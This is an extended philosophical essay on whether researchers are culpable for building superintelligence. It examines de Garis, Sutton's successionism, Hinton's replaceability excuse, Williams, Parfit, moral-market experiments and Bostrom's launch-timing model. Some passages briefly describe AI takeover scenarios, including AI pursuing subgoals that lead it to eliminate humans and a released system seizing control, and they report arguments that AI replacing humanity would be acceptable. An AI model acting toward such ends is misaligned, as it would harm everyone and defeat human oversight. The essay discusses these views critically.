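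Roughly half of his audiences answered no, and he kept building. By the time of the conference paper, he was directing a four-year project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved networks. According to the same paper, military rivalry between China and the United States would entrench Cosmism in both countries' defence departments. He retired in 2010 and took up advanced mathematics and physics, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012).

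De Garis's warning still has some value, because people are better off hearing about a danger from someone who is creating it than not hearing about it at all. A true Cosmist, he pointed out, would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He was also unusually honest about himself for a researcher with funding, even when it damaged his own case. He asked himself in print whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die. His "cold Cosmist side" said yes, the rest of him found the idea "totally repulsive", and he did not resolve the conflict.

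Warning people about a danger doesn't remove the duty not to expose them to it. A researcher who warns that his machines could destroy humanity still has to stop helping to build them.

### The case for letting AI replace us

A thorough successionist, who believes AI would be a worthy replacement for humanity, would not share de Garis's torment, because they would find it less terrible to believe that their work could kill everyone.

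The best-known defender of this view is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommended embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him asking another audience to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all", and then asking whether that would be so bad. He called it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last for ever. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that, when asked about extinction on another occasion, he said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back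 from being the best it could be.

The argument for this is better than its critics usually admit. Whatever makes a human life valuable, such as understanding, love or joy, may not depend on being made of flesh. If machines could have more of it than we do, a future full of them could be better than one full of us. Every generation gives way to the next, and parents are usually pleased when their children surpass them. Sutton also argued, in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that keeping powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. If such systems turn out to be conscious, this is a serious objection to permanent human control.

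Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable and resisting it is futile. He gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power.

Even if it will, that doesn't settle whether we should welcome it, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make murder acceptable. People could also create a common authority, at least over AI, and capability restraint is a proposal to do so. Sutton opposes it. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he urges people to "resist the calls for centralised control", which he regards as a product of fear and a threat to cooperation. He may be right about the dangers of central control, but he can't treat its absence as a fact of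 nature while also campaigning to preserve that absence.

The comparison with children is weaker than it seems, because parents who are proud of being surpassed don't expect their children to kill them. Sutton's argument makes it easier to accept a population that dwindles over centuries as people freely choose other forms of life, but it does very little to justify a takeover that kills eight billion people who wanted to live. His remark about holding the universe back also depends on an uncertain assumption, because nobody knows whether the machines that replaced us would feel anything. If they didn't, human art and feeling would have been lost in exchange for faster computation.

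People's calm when they discuss human extinction may also be somewhat unreal. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people who would never dream of hurting a child will hear about extinction and say that perhaps our species doesn't deserve to survive. This is a reason to ask supporters of successionism whether they have their own families in mind, though it doesn't refute their view.

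Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view to Sutton's. He has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and efforts to prevent extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Elon Musk has often told the story of falling out with Page over this. In the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case machines would destroy humanity. Page, exasperated, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

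This quarrel was private, and the story flatters Musk. Although he took humanity's side in the argument, he has since started an AI company, explaining in June 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

### The objection to utilitarians at AI companies

Nobody has properly measured how many people in the industry would accept AI replacing humanity. AI Frontiers cites guesses by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally better than we are. These are only his impressions, but they fit the remarks Sun heard about human control. Michael Druggan, of Musk's company xAI, announced shortly after posting such opinions that he no longer worked there, so others may have learned to keep quiet.

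The essay in AI Frontiers, which its readers attribute to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, treats the larger group as the greater concern. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel, regardless of species. Suppose that AIs could turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than people can. A strict utilitarian would then have to give them the electricity, and in the extreme case the planet. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. The essay argues that even this compromise shows humans would lose if there were a conflict.

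In their scenario, voters decide to keep humans in charge and limit what AIs may do. A utilitarian inside a company believes this throws away an immense amount of future happiness, and releases a system that can take control. Such a person could risk human extinction without wanting it.

The logic is sound as far as it goes, but the evidence about people is thin. The essay relies heavily on friendships, marriages and past housemates to connect company leaders with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. Sharing a house with someone in 2016 is poor evidence of what a person would do with a superintelligence, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. Its proposal that government should one day block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies is also worrying. A rule against releasing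 dangerous systems would address the same fear without requiring anyone to inspect employees' moral philosophy.

Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of the essay, also objected that a utilitarian may well want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. One argued that an AI with badly chosen goals wouldn't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even a person who wants a universe of happy machines needs to solve alignment first, though another pointed out that a misaligned AI might still pursue its own wellbeing very effectively. The need to solve alignment is probably the best reply, because someone who expects a glorious cosmic future has even more to lose from a botched superintelligence than someone who only wants to live another year.

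One commenter complained that the essay assumes impartiality is wrong because its conclusions are unpleasant. Slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics. Under "eigenism", the essay's own alternative, people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to them. According to the same commenter, eigenism's founding paper implies that the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The essay therefore leaves open whether it is wrong to prefer one's own species, or wrong to refuse to.

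### Williams on loyalty to one's species

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* defends favouring humans because they are human against the charge that this is speciesism, a prejudice like racism or sexism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, the philosopher Christopher Grau (2016) sets out and defends Williams's argument.

Williams starts by denying that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one. We can rescue a person before a dog because humans are more important to us, without believing that they are important to the universe. Critics reply that we should care about features such as rationality or the capacity to suffer, whoever has them. Williams asks why those features deserve special treatment. If it is because we value them, we also value being human. If it is because they are simply better, the critic is picturing our favourite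 qualities as "being cheered on by the universe", which assumes the cosmic point of view that Williams rejected.

Williams adds that racists and sexists have usually backed up their preferences with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, while "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without that support. None of this justifies cruelty to animals, and he thought that extending our sympathy to them was itself a human trait.

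Williams then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He suspected that opponents of speciesism might have to collaborate with them. For everyone else, the only question left is "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). He argued that loyalty to one's species is a moral idea we already have, and that it resembles loyalty to a people or a culture under threat.

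Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher whom de Garis once tried to persuade to write a book on artilect ethics, answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge would find it necessary to remove humanity to prevent much greater misery. But if it were necessary, he wrote, we should overcome the tribal instinct and accept it.

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, objected that species is an arbitrary category. If we discovered that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we would hardly care, so biology can't be what matters. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human in the everyday sense. This answers Savulescu's objection, but it also lets the successionist argue that if silicon people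 can be "us", perhaps some future AIs can be too. Those AIs would presumably have to share our lives to qualify, though, and it would be hard to count an AI that killed everyone as one of us.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, raises a harder problem. Some group loyalties are admirable and others are vile, so calling something a loyalty doesn't show which kind it is. Williams knew how much violence people have committed in the name of their group. His argument shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense without any justification from the universe, but not how much that loyalty should weigh against other things.

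This debate may matter less to a researcher building superintelligence than its heat suggests. Williams's aliens arrive uninvited, but researchers would be creating the superintelligence themselves. And people can object to gambling with the lives of those who haven't agreed to it without ranking humans above other minds. Singer's impartial judge would object too, unless the expected benefits were overwhelming and there were no safer way to get them. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence, but Page's insult wouldn't apply to them. They write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they care about strange and alien minds too.

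### Can anyone betray humanity?

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit doubts that a person can betray a whole species. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2004) distinguishes "thick" relations, which we have with family, friends and our own nation, from "thin" relations with strangers who share only our humanity. Thick relations depend on shared memories. In his later book *On Betrayal*, discussed in The New York Review of Books, he concludes that "where there is no thick relation there is no betrayal".

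On this view, betrayal means breaking faith with people who were counting on you in particular. Most of humanity has never heard of de Garis, so a researcher like him who endangered eight billion strangers would wrong them terribly but wouldn't betray them.

The reviewer thinks Margalit draws the line in the wrong place. In 1938 Britain agreed at Munich to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, a country the prime minister said the British knew nothing about. The British had very little relation to the Czechs, yet Clement Attlee, the leader of the opposition, said Britain had betrayed them, and it is hard to disagree. The example doesn't carry over perfectly, since the Czechs were a definite people with a definite enemy. But it suggests that strangers can have a claim on our loyalty when their survival depends on what we decide.

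The relations among all humans may also be a little thicker than Margalit allows. We share ancestors, as *Decent Conduct toward Animals* points out in explaining humanism as loyalty to one's own kind. Margalit also believes that everyone has a moral duty to remember "gross crimes against humanity", according to a review from the Hoover Institution. If we all have such memories to keep, we have at least the beginnings of the shared past that he thinks thick relations require.

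A researcher who gambles with all of humanity also gambles with their own parents, children, friends and neighbours, and those relations are as thick as any. De Garis was glad that he would die peacefully in his bed, but feared that his grandchildren would see the war and probably die in it. Even on Margalit's strict definition, someone who knowingly helps to cause such a war could be betraying the people closest to them.

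Margalit also thinks it is worse to betray others out of conviction than for money. The reviewer agrees, because a person who betrays for a creed denies that the victims' lives have value. By that standard, a successionist who builds superintelligence in the hope that it replaces us does something worse than a colleague who ignores the danger for the salary. De Garis is somewhere between them. He thought losing humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects, but unlike most traitors, he warned the people he might be betraying.

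## Geoffrey Hinton: "somebody else would have"

De Garis feared his machines from early on and kept building them. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, worked for about fifty years on the methods behind today's AI without giving human extinction much thought, and became frightened only shortly before he retired. He has since talked many times about his part in developing AI, and one of his explanations is the replaceability argument.

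Hinton worked on neural networks that learn by adjusting their own connections, unlike de Garis, who bred his. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, which broke the records for recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their company, and Hinton worked at Google for ten years. National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026), a photographer's profile of him, says that nearly every major AI system today shows AlexNet's influence.

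### What Hinton said when he left Google

The New York Times reported Hinton's departure on 1 May 2023. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). According to the Times, part of him now regretted his life's work, a line that The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeats. But when Lazarus (2023) asked him about regret at almost the same time, for *The godfather of AI*, he answered, "I don't really have regrets." He also told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months.

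He gave Lazarus the same excuse, now calling it "standard". He also said that working on AI was "a wise decision at the time" because, until very recently, the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain.

If Hinton didn't know about the danger, that may excuse him, but the claim that somebody else would have done the same work is supposed to excuse him even if he knew all about it. A person who joins a frontier lab today, after years of public warnings, can't plead ignorance and has only the second defence.

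Newspapers often describe Hinton's departure from Google by saying he quit to speak out. He encouraged this account at the time. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his tweet that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". But in a July 2025 episode of the One Decision podcast, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he called the story of the honest scientist "a myth". He said he was 75, kept forgetting things when he programmed, and wanted to retire. His wish to talk freely at a conference affected only the exact date he left.

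Google had invited him to stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He refused because, he said, "You can't take their money and then not be influenced". This is a good reason to listen to him more closely now than in 2022, but it also casts doubt on what he believed during his decade at the company. In a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said he went there because his son has learning difficulties and he needed several million dollars to be sure the son would never end up on the street.

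### Guilt, hindsight and negligence

When Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he told the press conference that there are two kinds of regret. One is guilt about doing something you knew you shouldn't have done. The other is regret about something you would do again in the same circumstances but which "may in the end not turn out well". *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (Johnston, 2024) reports that Hinton claimed only the second kind, because he feared that systems more intelligent than us might eventually take control.

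He has kept to this distinction. At another press conference that December, he repeated that he would do the same again, according to CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later, a journalist asked him whether he felt responsible for putting humanity in such danger. He answered that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks", so he didn't "feel guilty", according to TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025).

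His guilty regret is close to the ordinary idea of guilt, though narrower, since people can feel guilty about things they did not know were wrong. His hindsight regret resembles Williams's agent-regret, which a lorry driver feels when he has killed a child through no fault of his own. The resemblance was strongest in January 2026, when Hinton told the BBC he was "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", as quoted in NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'*. That sadness is about his own part in developing AI, so only someone who helped build it could feel it.

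But the "normal excuse" is an awkward response to agent-regret. Suppose the lorry driver told the child's parents that another lorry was close behind and would have hit the child anyway. Even if true, this would console nobody, because the driver is tormented by having done it himself. If Hinton feels something like agent-regret, being replaceable can't make the feeling go away, and he may have been right to call the thought that somebody else would have done it a consolation.

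Hinton's distinction also leaves out negligence, when people don't know that what they are doing is dangerous but should have found out. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in his reply to Williams, imagined a driver who hits a child after failing to have his brakes checked. The driver did not knowingly do wrong, but he can blame himself as well as bad luck.

Hinton comes close to accusing himself of this. On the One Decision podcast, he said his bad decision was that he "should have realized much sooner" what the dangers would be. In an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled that Alan Turing had hinted in the early 1950s that machines smarter than us would be the end of us. De Garis was writing about the danger in 1989. So others had already raised the possibility, but Hinton put off thinking about it because superintelligence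 seemed so far away.

How much blame this deserves depends on the date. In the 1980s, neural networks could do very little, so halting the work for fear of extinction would have been eccentric, and a worried researcher could reasonably have decided to think about it later. By the late 2010s, Hinton worked for one of the richest companies in the world, which was spending heavily to make the networks bigger, and the time to think about the danger had more or less come. Most people never publicly change their minds about their life's work but, to his credit, Hinton did so at 75, after ChatGPT and a Google system that could explain why a joke was funny had helped convince him of the danger.

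### What he says now

Hinton has become more alarmed since he left. In September 2026, the month he briefed US senators, he explained that AI could end humanity even if no one told it to, because a system can work out subgoals that lead it to try to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

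In November he said a worried researcher could either work for a company such as Anthropic, which he thinks worries more about safety than the others, and hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow down. He told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind.

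In 2023 Hinton told Lazarus there was no chance whatsoever of a pause, because China wouldn't join one, and as late as July 2025 he saw no chance of stopping AI's development. He is now asking for a slowdown, which is less than a stop but still something he once thought hopeless.

Hinton can ask for capability restraint and still believe that he was replaceable. A company can replace one researcher who refuses to do the work, but if a law binds every company, nobody is left to do it instead. "Somebody else would have" applies at best to people who act alone, so it gives no reason to oppose capability restraint.

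### How replaceable was Hinton?

Hinton told TMTPost that without Newton or Einstein science would have been delayed for a long time, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two". When asked whether he would undo his work, he told the BBC in January 2026 that he would not, because AI would have come anyway and he had perhaps sped it up "by a week or so", according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

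Hinton is partly right that somebody else would have done it. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, is often credited to the 1986 paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, but Paul Werbos had described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. By 2012, when AlexNet appeared, researchers had fast graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled photographs, and somebody would surely have combined them before long.

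But a week or two is hard to reconcile with the rest of what Hinton says about his career. In the Singju Post interview, he recalls that almost everybody thought neural networks were a crazy way to make AI. In the Nobel interview, he says mainstream AI researchers "basically refused" to let people publish on them in their journals. He also says that he and Terry Sejnowski invented one kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, together, and that neither would have had the theory without the other. One person matters in a field made up of a few stubborn people whom everyone else ignores.

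Hinton does think other individuals could have sped up the field. In a transcript on blog.est.im, he says that John von Neumann and Turing both believed in the brain-like approach, and that it would have been accepted "much sooner" if either had lived. If one more believer in the 1950s could have brought neural networks forward by years, losing one of the few believers in the 1980s should have delayed them by more than a week. Von Neumann and Turing were already famous, unlike the young Hinton, but a delay of months or a few years seems at least as likely as a week. Hinton's modesty about his achievements also makes his responsibility look smaller.

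Even a week's delay is not obviously small when a technology could kill everyone. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A week would then lower it by about 0.02 points, which for 8 billion people means about 1.5 million fewer expected deaths. That estimate is too high for Hinton's work, because safety researchers mostly started after neural networks succeeded, so a week's delay in the 1980s would have delayed them by about a week too. It also leaves out whatever people would lose by getting AI's benefits later.

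### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) contains the best-known discussion of the excuse. In Williams's example, George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. He is offering George the job partly because this other candidate alarms him.

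A utilitarian who counts only outcomes will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams does not dispute that these outcomes are better. But he thinks many people will doubt whether taking the job could be the right answer, and he tries to explain why.

If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent the zealot from doing as for what he does himself. Williams calls this negative responsibility. George's opposition to the weapons then counts as one preference among many, to be overridden whenever other people's plans outweigh it. But that opposition is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Williams sees the demand that George drop it whenever someone else's zeal changes the calculation as an attack on his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own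 convictions.

Critics have found this self-indulgent, since the people the zealot's weapons kill would hardly care that George kept his integrity. The complaint is serious but partly mistaken. When George refuses, he is thinking about nerve gas and the people it kills, and it would be rather strange for him to think about his integrity at all.

Hinton has been in something like George's position twice. According to Lazarus, he once left a job in the United States because the State Department funded AI research, and he loathed autonomous weapons. Somebody else presumably took the money. Decades later, he sold his company to Google when he had a vulnerable son to provide for, as George had his children. He did not think selling it was terrible, so he had no scruple to overcome. His earlier departure suggests that when he did have a scruple, the normal excuse that somebody else would do it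 was not enough for him.

Williams also made the case more favourable to taking the job than real life usually is. The older chemist knows who will get the post if George refuses, whereas a person with an offer from a frontier lab is normally guessing. And George does good only by working more slowly than his rival would. Frontier labs pay enormous salaries to people they expect to be better than the next candidate, and someone hired for that reason can't also claim George's excuse. A safety-minded researcher may still say that the rival would build the same thing less safely, but that is the race argument, and it depends on the researcher making a difference.

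### Beans, gunmen and reactors

Jonathan Glover's article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) distinguishes two thoughts that people often confuse. A scientist offered a weapons job may think that the result will be the same whether or not he takes it, or that taking it will make a difference too small to matter.

Glover uses a story to attack the idea that very small differences don't matter. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit eats one villager's beans. Some of the bandits feel bad, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but all the villagers still go hungry. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong the second time. Glover's solution is to count each bandit's share of the harm even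 when it is too small for anyone to perceive.

The beans story rebuts the excuse "I am only one of thousands", but not Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

Derek Parfit comes closer in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics, and he begins with an example that supports Hinton. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, joining in counts as saving 25 people, which is more than ten. Parfit rightly calls this a mistake, because what you achieve depends on what would have happened without you. If you leave, the fifth person takes your place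 and all 110 people live.

This is the replaceability argument, and anyone who rejects it outright has to explain why the fifth rescuer doesn't count. But Parfit thinks it is also a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, even though together they killed a man. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference.

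Both gunmen fired, while the person who would have replaced Hinton did nothing, so the comparison is imperfect. A better one is a profession in which everyone is ready to take everyone else's job. If they had all declined, nobody would have built the machine. Each can say that someone else would have done the work, but that is true only because the others are willing to do it too. It would be odd if a wrong became acceptable just because enough people were prepared to commit it.

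Parfit also warns against ignoring tiny chances. Nuclear engineers, for example, shouldn't disregard a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day. There are many reactors, each with many parts, and they run every day, so that risk is soon run a million times.

### A worked example

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, or 800 million expected deaths, and one researcher contributes one part in 100,000 of that risk. Her work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Parfit's engineer was tempted to ignore a chance of the same size.

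Now suppose that if she had turned down the job, the company would have hired someone who did 95% as much. Her real effect is then the remaining 5%, or 400 expected deaths. The result for other replacements is easy to work out:

| How much of her contribution a replacement would have made | Expected deaths she adds by taking the job |
|---|---|
| None | 8,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 400 |
| 99.9% | 8 |
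| 105% | 400 fewer |

The excuse removes 7,600 of the 8,000 expected deaths, but the remaining 400 would still be a monstrous thing to have on one's conscience. To bring her effect below one expected death, the replacement would have to do more than 99.98% of what she did. In the last row she is in George's position, and taking the job saves lives because the other candidate is worse.

The example rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky. It assumes a 10% risk, and at 0.1% her 400 deaths would become four. It divides the risk equally among researchers, but most may add almost nothing while a few with the decisive ideas add a lot. It counts only deaths among people now alive and leaves out the benefits of AI. It assumes she does capabilities research, but good safety research could mean she lowers the risk. It also treats her choice as hers alone, although people who think like her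 may well be deciding the same way.

The 95% is the figure people are most likely to invent to suit themselves. When a researcher leaves the labour market, pay for such researchers rises slightly. The higher pay draws in some replacements, but it also leads companies to hire slightly fewer researchers. The fraction of her work that gets replaced is *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* measures how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay and *d* how strongly companies' hiring does. To get 95%, supply has to respond nineteen times as strongly as hiring. If the two respond equally, only half of her work gets replaced and 4,000 deaths remain.

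Supply probably responds strongly to higher pay in warehouse work but much less in frontier research, at least for years at a time, because nobody can produce an experienced researcher quickly however much a company offers. Jasmine Sun cited pay packages of around $100 million as a sign of how few such people there are, and those packages make little sense if the next candidate is 95% as good. A junior engineer with ten thousand rivals can say "somebody else would have" with much more justification than a famous scientist can. When a lab replaces a researcher by hiring from a competitor, the competitor then has a vacancy, so calculating the effect of the first researcher's departure requires following the chain until someone enters from outside the field or a job stays unfilled.

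### What people do with the excuse in experiments

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people in Germany either take 10 euros and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and let the mouse live out its natural life. The mice were healthy surplus laboratory animals that would normally have been gassed. When people decided alone, 45.9% took the money. When one seller and one buyer bargained over the mouse's life, 72.2% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 75.9% did.

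A seller could think that somebody else would trade only in the larger market, where a refused buyer could go to another seller. But that market raised the figure by less than four points over the market with a single seller. Most of the change came from bargaining itself, so this famous result is fairly weak evidence about replacement.

It has also received mixed support from later studies. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir attributed the decline to people facing the choice repeatedly rather than to the market itself. *Competition and Moral Behavior*, published the same year by Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues, pooled 45 experimental designs from different research teams and more than 18,000 participants. Competition made people behave very slightly worse on average, by about 0.085 of a standard deviation, and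 the effect varied a good deal between designs.

Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). A person is pivotal if the outcome depends on what that person does. The study put people in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone decided at the same time, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. About 59% took the money, compared with about 46% of people deciding alone. The researchers repeated the experiment with a charity in place of the mice and found the same effect, which grew when people played a second time. People who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were more willing to take the money.

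If each of the other seven people has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that they all refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3%. A refusal therefore saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. Although refusing was about nine times less effective in the group, roughly four people in ten still refused. Some of them probably overestimated their influence. The rest seem to have been like George, and did not want to be the one who did it.

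In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir studied when people use the excuse. In some situations, a participant could prevent a selfish act by refusing to do it. In others, another participant could then step in and do it. When participants shared a social norm that the act was immoral, the possibility of replacement made no clear difference to what they did. Without such a norm, they behaved more selfishly if someone else could do it instead. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), by Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman, is less reassuring. When traders could each make many trades, so that a few unscrupulous people could supply everyone, moral restraint collapsed, mainly because traders thought others would trade anyway.

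The percentages from these experiments can't be applied to careers, because the decisions are too different. A participant decides anonymously, in one afternoon, whether to give up ten euros, and knows exactly what will happen to the mouse. A researcher's decision affects their salary, where they live and who their friends are, and the harm probably won't happen but would kill the researcher too if it did. Researchers can also argue with their colleagues, write to newspapers or organise, which the experiments did not allow. Nor can the experiments show whether the excuse is a good one, because in the groups of eight, most people who thought their refusal would save nothing were correct.

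Bartling and Özdemir's result about norms is the most likely to carry over to AI research, since it concerns how people reason rather than how much they are paid. Biologists mostly agree that building a plague weapon is wrong, and few would take such a job just because a colleague would otherwise take it. AI researchers don't agree in this way about building superintelligence. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. If the experiments are any guide, "somebody else would have" will be most persuasive in a profession whose members haven't agreed on whether their work is wrong.

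## Nick Bostrom: the argument that building it soon serves people now alive

A researcher who thinks the benefits of superintelligence are worth the risk doesn't need Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Jasmine Sun thinks this benefit argument was the most common answer she heard at the frontier labs, usually as a hope of ending disease.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but he also makes the most careful version of the argument for building it soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people now alive can expect longer lives if somebody builds it fairly soon, even if doing so carries a risk of extinction that most of them would find appalling.

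### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom argues that humanity isn't safe even if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great change in medicine everyone now alive will die too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He therefore rejects the comparison critics often make between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette with everybody's lives, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

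Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient may live several more months, but his daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rises. The operation could kill him immediately, but if it works he gains many years in better health. A sensible patient might accept a frightening risk for that chance, or wait a while if a better surgeon were on the way.

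The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It leaves out people who might be born later and what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these things are important, and he doesn't present the restricted view as the whole of ethics.

His simplest calculation starts from the 40 years that an average person has left. Suppose superintelligence cured ageing, so that everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average before an accident or something similar killed them. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life whenever

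(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, but few people face that choice, because a launch can usually be delayed.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which safety research gradually lowers the risk and people go on dying in the meantime. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *n* the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the speed at which that risk shrinks. A launch after *t* years gives the average person this many further years of life:

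E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) / *n*

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by 1,400 years. The wait that gives the longest expected life is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. In plain words, another year's wait is worth it if the year lowers the risk by more percentage points than the percentage of people who die during it. (This is slightly too strict, because the people who die would have gained nothing from a launch that failed.)

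Some of Bostrom's results are below.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| By 10% of its level | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% of its level | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. The hardest result to accept is in the top row, where the model gives "launch now" for a 50% risk that falls by only 1% of its current level each year, because the risk would take about 70 years to halve and most people now alive would be dead by then.

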